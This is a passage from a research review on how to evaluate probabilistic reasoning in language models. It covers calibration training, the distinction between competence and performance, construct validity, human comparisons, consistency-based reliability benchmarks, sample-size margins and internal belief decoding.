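where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options, a measure of how spread out they are. Equal probabilities give a consistency of 0, and certainty gives 1. Suppose a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others, including the right one. Its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy is 0.01.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, though part of the difference may come from reading the prediction internally instead of asking for it. Qwen3.5-9B shows the two patterns behind this average:

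| Test questions | Correlation of confidence with accuracy | Correlation of confidence with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, while the training set contained harder multiplication and easy addition and subtraction. A model could therefore learn how well it does on very similar problems. The medical test topics were less similar to the training topics, and the models' predictions there followed consistency more closely. The models often predicted success on questions where they firmly preferred a wrong option.

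Models trained on arithmetic switched in the same way, with predictions that followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across all the datasets, the predictions moved further towards consistency as the test questions became less similar to the training questions. The models learned to follow consistency early in training. They learned to predict their actual accuracy later, and mainly on questions similar to the training ones.

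Consistency is still a useful signal. The medical predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy, because a model that strongly favours one option is usually right. But consistency can't reveal a mistake that the model makes consistently. Meyer and colleagues found the same weakness in agreement between repeated runs. One model made nine errors on 100 trivia questions, and for four of them, three further attempts all gave the same wrong answer.

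### Whether training teaches a response format

Better scores after training may not come from better reasoning. A small model may fail at first because it handles the conversation badly or doesn't give the kind of answer the evaluation requires, and any training with similar conversations could correct that.

Qiu and colleagues' second set of models, trained on correct answers, is a good control. These models were trained on the same kind of conversation as the Bayesian-trained models and answered in the same form, but learned from different recommendations. On web shopping, Qwen rose from 43% to 66% with training on correct answers and to 69% with training on Bayesian guesses. Most of its gain therefore didn't need the Bayesian guesses, and format familiarity could account for a large part of it. Gemma rose from 54% to 61% with correct answers and to 73% with Bayesian guesses, so most of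 its gain depended on the Bayesian guesses. On flights and hotels, Bayesian training beat training on correct answers by 11 to 15 points for these two models, which is hard to attribute to format.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar control, training on the same scenarios but with only the average answer, such as 34 for Felix, instead of the whole distribution. Llama's calibration error on MMLU then fell only to 0.216, compared with 0.112 after training on whole distributions, so the distributions clearly mattered. But the calibration figures come from next-token probabilities, and a model trained to spread its probability over many numbers may also spread it over the options A to D. That would be a habit of answering more than a judgment about each question, and it would produce the general drop in confidence that temperature scaling can imitate.

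Format can't explain the results of Yax and colleagues, because they read every prediction from the trained models in the same way. But the predictions measured different things for different subjects.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared Qiu and colleagues' Bayesian-trained Gemma with the version trained on correct answers. They inserted an artificial belief about the user, such as a strong preference for low prices, into the middle layers of each model. They then checked whether the model's recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayesian-trained model passed 77% of the time, while the model trained on correct answers passed 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

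They also decoded each model's beliefs about the user and calculated recommendations from them with the ideal assistant's formula. This raised agreement with the ideal assistant only from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained model, but from 69% to 78% for the other model, which therefore had information about the user that it wasn't using. In the weather results, a model could also estimate hail well and still not use the estimate when deciding. Putting the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs into the other model raised its pass rate only from 52% to 61%, so better beliefs weren't enough without a way of using them.

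These results suggest that probabilistic reasoning involves partly separate skills, at least in small models. A model can get better at estimating a probability, acting on one, or recognizing when its answer is unsettled, with little effect on the other two skills. The skills do overlap somewhat, because training on flights helped with shopping and training on invented contests improved estimates of real quantities. Transfer was strongest when the new task had the same form as the old one, with a user revealing preferences one choice at a time.

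The results may not apply to the strongest current models. The training studies used models with at most about 14 billion parameters, and many of the tests called for an immediate answer. A large model in reasoning mode can write out a probability before it decides. Sun and colleagues' model had to do this in the format where training on probabilities helped most. The written probability would then connect two separately learned skills, estimating probabilities and using them to make decisions. This may be why GPT-5.5's decisions matched its probabilities well with reasoning and much less well without it.

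## What would count as evidence of probabilistic competence

Suppose a model calculates posteriors correctly on new problems, answers "switch" to the golden sheep problem, and estimates the risk of hail well but ignores its estimate when deciding whether to issue a warning. Researchers could agree on these results and still disagree about whether the model can reason about probability, because they mean different things by competence.

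### Competence and performance

The distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance as the actual use of it. People make false starts and lose track of long sentences even when they know the grammar, so their speech reflects their knowledge only indirectly.

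In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student performs well by cheating or a competent student performs badly because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily accept that a language model may succeed without competence, but seldom consider that it may fail despite having it.

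Some failures on probability problems seem excusable. Gemma 4 31B gave one protein more than ten times its correct probability with reasoning mode off, but got the exact posterior with it on. Millière and Rathkopf compare this kind of limit to making a student solve a problem without pen and paper.

A memorized answer can also interfere with a method the model has learned. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments on small networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A network could already have formed a general method while memorized sums still lowered its score on new ones. Something similar may have happened to the models that Malek and colleagues tested, which did better on an easy puzzle about chameleons when it was reworded to be about football fans.

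Such excuses can be used to defend any claim of competence against any result. An evaluator can test an excuse by removing the suspected obstacle and checking whether performance recovers. Gemma 4's performance did recover. But when Avena and colleagues gave models misleading hints, reasoning mode did not clearly reduce the damage, so a lack of written working can't explain those failures.

### Invariance, internal beliefs and tools

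One view is that competence means succeeding reliably when irrelevant details of a problem change. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023), a study of word meaning, describes competent behaviour as caused by the relevant properties of a task and unaffected by the others. In the mammogram problem, the relevant properties are the prior and the likelihoods, so the answer should depend on them and not on the story. Avena and colleagues appeal to something like this view when they deny that current models are genuine probabilistic reasoners.

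Other researchers look for competence inside the model. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that the probabilities a model assigns to strings of words reflect its competence, while its replies to prompts reflect its performance. This distinction works well for grammar. A model that gives "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied" is sensitive to the rule for subject-verb agreement, even if it can't answer a question about it.

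The suggestion works much less well for judgments about events, for the reason Wagner and Abend give. A next-token probability of 100% for "heads" may mean only that "heads" is the best reply. Anyone who defines probabilistic competence by the model's internal states therefore has to find another internal quantity that behaves like a belief.

Millière and Rathkopf are less demanding about the form of the mechanism. They count a general algorithm for addition as competence even if no human adds that way, but they don't count a giant table of memorized sums, because it is useless for new sums.

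A third view counts a model as competent if it performs adequately with whatever tools are available. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows from software engineering to argue that evaluators should assess a service's reliability for specified users and conditions of use. A hospital that buys a service that can run Python mainly wants to know whether the whole service returns good probabilities. By this standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on the hard version of ProteinWorld with Python and badly without it.

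Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute that shows why tools cause disagreement. Language models did well on puzzles about continuing a pattern of letters, but worse when Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models could not do reliably without a Python interpreter.

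Whether a model's success with a tool is evidence of probabilistic competence depends partly on which part of the task the tool performs. When an interpreter counts letters, the model still has to work out the analogy, but on BLInD, ProbLog did all the probability theory for GPT-4.

For most purposes the first view seems the most useful, because outsiders can test it without access to the model's internals, and it bears directly on whether success will extend to a new problem. Evaluators should report results both with and without tools, because the two measure different things.

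### Whether a test measures probabilistic reasoning

Psychologists faced a similar problem because they cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly and have to test for them. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used "construct" to mean an attribute that test performance is supposed to reflect. A test has construct validity to the extent that the evidence supports interpreting its scores as a measure of that attribute.

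BLInD is a sample of problems about small networks of coloured events. If somebody claims only that a model can solve problems of this type, the sample needs to be representative of them, which Cronbach and Meehl call content validity. Calling the score a measure of probabilistic reasoning is a stronger claim and needs further evidence.

Cronbach and Meehl give an example of how to work out what a test measures. Suppose students who score higher on a test have sweatier palms when told they failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures ambition, the scores should also be related to the students' career aims. A negligible relationship would make ambition an unlikely explanation.

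Clarke and colleagues ran the same kind of check on CLadder, using a random forest. The result was worse for the benchmark, because the random forest scored well without any causal reasoning.

Cronbach and Meehl also warn that when two tests of one construct disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the construct. If a model excels at textbook exercises but can't recognize its own mistakes, both tests may be sound, and "probabilistic reasoning" may be a name for several abilities, as the training experiments suggest.

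Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested.

Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems. But the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so they recommend assessing these skills separately, as Nafar and colleagues did for BLInD by separating reading from calculation. Bean and colleagues also want a clearer argument before anyone treats the GSM8K score as a measure of logical reasoning.

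Another of their examples is exams that forbid calculators. These exams use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so scores may not predict performance with awkward numbers. Scores on textbook probability problems with a prior of 1% and a sensitivity of 90% have the same limitation.

### A fair comparison with people

People often neglect base rates, giving too little weight to the prior. In the mammogram problem, someone who does this might answer 90%, the test's sensitivity, instead of 9.2%. Most people also see no advantage in switching when they first encounter the Monty Hall problem. Few would conclude from these errors that people can't reason about uncertainty at all.

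One reason for caution is that people do much better when the same problem is presented in another form. In 1995, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed that more people answer correctly when a problem uses natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from one population. Feufel and colleagues found a similar difference among medical students.

This may mean that people have the competence and that percentages obscure it. But counts also make the calculation easier. If we know that 9 women with cancer and 89 without it test positive, those counts already include the prior, and we only have to divide 9 by 98. The comparison is also worth making for models. A model that can convert percentages into counts in its written working should do equally well with both, so a large gap would suggest that its accuracy depends on familiarity with the format.

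*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), which is about grammar, criticizes the double standard of expecting models to be almost perfect before crediting them with human-like competence, while ignoring people's mistakes. Test conditions can also be unequal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models get only the question.

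These differences can reverse a result. In a case that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people who had received training and feedback beat language models on sentences with nested clauses. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples to match that preparation, the models did as well as the people or better. A fair probability test would give people and models the same examples and the same chance to write out their working.

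The right human comparison group for the golden sheep problem is people who know the original Monty Hall problem, because someone who has never heard of it can't be misled by remembering the answer. *The Riddle Riddle* excluded the equivalent group from its human results.

Human performance is a sensible standard for whether a model has any probabilistic competence, since hardly anyone would have it if one mistake on a counterintuitive puzzle ruled it out. But a system that advises doctors about test results needs to do better than the average person, who gets the mammogram problem wrong. A widely used model could also repeat the same mistake for thousands of patients, whereas different doctors make different mistakes.

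### Requiring a correct answer every time

Most benchmarks report the average accuracy of single attempts, which doesn't show whether a model would solve the same problem again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind released in November 2026, tests this with 544 easy questions arranged in families of four. It is a general test, not a test of probability. More than half the questions include an image, and one asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

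Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the exam groups questions into families of four, which share the same underlying logic but differ in wording, objects or layout. A model passes a family only if it answers each question correctly in all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. All five scored 100% on a measure that requires only one success in several attempts. Kelly and colleagues infer that the models have the necessary ability but don't use it consistently.

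The two figures also contain information about the kind of mistakes involved. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on single attempts. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have passed

$$0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$$

or 70% of the families. It actually passed 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a minority of them. This matters in practice, because asking again and taking the commonest answer can correct occasional slips but not a mistake that a model makes nearly every time.

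Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question for a family only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong, so these scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to assess reliability, and this selection method is better suited to finding faults. A representative sample of a user's questions would probably reveal fewer new faults but provide better evidence of how reliably a model answers that user's questions.

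The human results are also a reason for some caution about requiring perfect consistency. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than any of the top five models. If errors were random, people at that level would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Their errors would probably cluster, so the real figure should be higher, but many people would still fail.

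A probability test could use the same design. One family of problems might contain the mammogram problem in percentages, the same problem in counts, a version about parcels, and a version with a prior of 2%. A model that applies Bayes' rule should solve all four every time.

### How many problems a test needs

The models in Avena and colleagues' study averaged 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive problems. To estimate how far this might be from their accuracy on all problems of the same kind, we can treat the 20 as a random sample. For an accuracy *p* on *n* problems, the usual 95% margin of error is

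$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.59 \times 0.41}{20}} \approx 0.22$$

The true figure could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.81. Larger sets narrow the margin slowly:

| Number of problems | Margin around 0.59 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.05 |

The formula assumes that every problem is either always solved or always failed. In this study, each problem's score is an average over models and runs, so the scores probably vary less and the margin is somewhat smaller. If their standard deviation were 0.3, the margin would be 0.13. The researchers also didn't choose the problems at random, and no formula for sampling error can correct for that.

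Testing a model on familiar and disguised forms of the same problems takes fewer problems than using two independent sets, because each problem serves as its own control. Suppose a model solves only the familiar form in 22% of pairs and only the disguised form in 2%, so its accuracy is 20 percentage points lower on the disguised form. With 19 pairs, the margin of error is also about 20 points, so the difference could barely be distinguished from zero. With 100 pairs, the margin is 9 points.

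Claims of near-perfect reliability need even larger samples. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 300 independent problems without an error. A perfect score on 50 textbook exercises is therefore compatible with a failure rate of several per cent.

Variants of one problem don't count as independent problems. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the exam's margins of error allow for this. The researchers drew whole families of variants at random, with replacement, 10,000 times, recalculated the score each time, and used the spread of the results as the margin. Treating all 544 questions as independent would have made the scores look more precise than they are.

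### Evidence from inside a model

The best evidence that a network can form something like a belief comes from artificial data. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) studied transformers (the type of network behind current language models) trained to predict symbols generated by a process with hidden states.

Suppose a machine moves at random among three hidden states and prints a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the machine is in each state. If the states are equally likely at first, and the first symbol printed is one that appears 80% of the time in state A but 10% of the time in B and in C, the probabilities become 80%, 10% and 10%. The machine may then change state, so the observer has to adjust the probabilities for that possible change before using the next symbol.

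Three probabilities that add up to 100% can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For one process in the study, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. The researchers recorded the activations in the network's residual stream, the internal state that passes from one layer to the next, and looked for a linear function that converted them into the observer's probabilities. The converted points closely matched the fractal, and the match improved during training, although the network was trained only to predict the next symbol and not to report those probabilities.

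This makes it harder to argue that predicting text can't produce Bayesian beliefs. But the process was small and its hidden states were known, whereas nobody can list the hidden states behind a patient's notes. A successful conversion also shows only that the information is present in the network, which might not use it.

Tsvilodub and colleagues went further in their work on flight recommendations by changing the model's internal beliefs as well as reading them. An evaluator who claims that a model holds a belief should likewise decode a probability, compare it with the exact posterior, and then alter that probability inside the model to see whether the answer changes accordingly.

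Internal evidence could help explain a failure on the golden sheep problem. If researchers could decode the correct 2/3 from a model that answers "switch", the model would have computed the probability but given the famous answer instead. If they couldn't, it would be more likely that the model lacks a method for the problem, though they might have looked in the wrong place. Internal evidence can't replace tests of behaviour, because a correct probability doesn't help a patient if it never affects the model's answer.

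### Separate tests for separate claims

Because the skills are partly separate, a single score for probabilistic reasoning would hide which of them a model has. A better approach would be to test each claim people make about a model separately, after specifying what result would refute it.

| Claim about the model | Task | Control | Measure | Refuted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates correctly from stated numbers | New generated problems with every assumption stated | The same problems with one necessary number removed | Share of answers within 0.01 of the exact value, by problem size | A collapse on larger problems, or equally good scores without the missing number |
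| Uses a method instead of a remembered answer | Famous problems, disguised versions, and versions with a different structure | Obscure problems retold in the same way | McNemar's test, and the size of the fall | A larger fall for famous problems, or the famous answer where it is wrong |
| Succeeds reliably | Families of four variants, with four runs each | Accuracy on single attempts | Share of families with all 16 answers correct | A share below the level required for the intended use |
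| Gives coherent probabilities | Parts and totals in separate conversations | Rewordings of each question | Persistent residual in log-odds | Gaps that keep the same sign across rewordings |
| Updates correctly on evidence | A series of observations with known likelihoods | The same observations in another order or as counts | KL divergence from the exact posterior after each step | Growing divergence, or a result that depends on the order |
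| Estimates unstated probabilities | Simulated cases with known probabilities, and real cases from the intended users | The overall frequency as the forecast for every case | KL divergence for simulated cases, Brier score and calibration for real ones | No improvement on the constant forecast |
| Recognizes its own mistakes | Questions on subjects outside any confidence training | Agreement among its repeated answers | How well confidence separates right from wrong answers with equal agreement | No separation |
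| Acts on its probabilities | Decisions under several pairs of costs | Decisions with its own stated probability supplied | Regret, split into belief loss and optimization residual | Choices that fit no single probability |

The control in the second row measures how much a new story lowers the score apart from any effect of familiarity. If famous problems lose 20 points and obscure ones lose 5, familiarity plausibly explains the 15-point difference.

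Evaluators should run each test with immediate answers, with reasoning mode, and with code execution, wherever the model allows it. If a failure disappears when the model can write out its steps, the immediate-answer test was probably measuring how much the model can calculate at once. If it disappears only with code, the evaluator should check whether the code does only the arithmetic or all of the probability theory as well.

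The reliability test needs around 400 families, or 6,400 answers in each condition, for a margin of about 5 percentage points. Writing the families is much harder than collecting the answers. A program can generate them with little effort, but models can learn its templates, as happened with CLadder. New stories avoid this problem but require checking every answer key for unstated assumptions. Most of these stories should stay private so that later models can't train on them.

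The test of unstated probabilities can't be fully standardized. A hospital would need cases from its own patients, because calibration in one population may not carry over to another.
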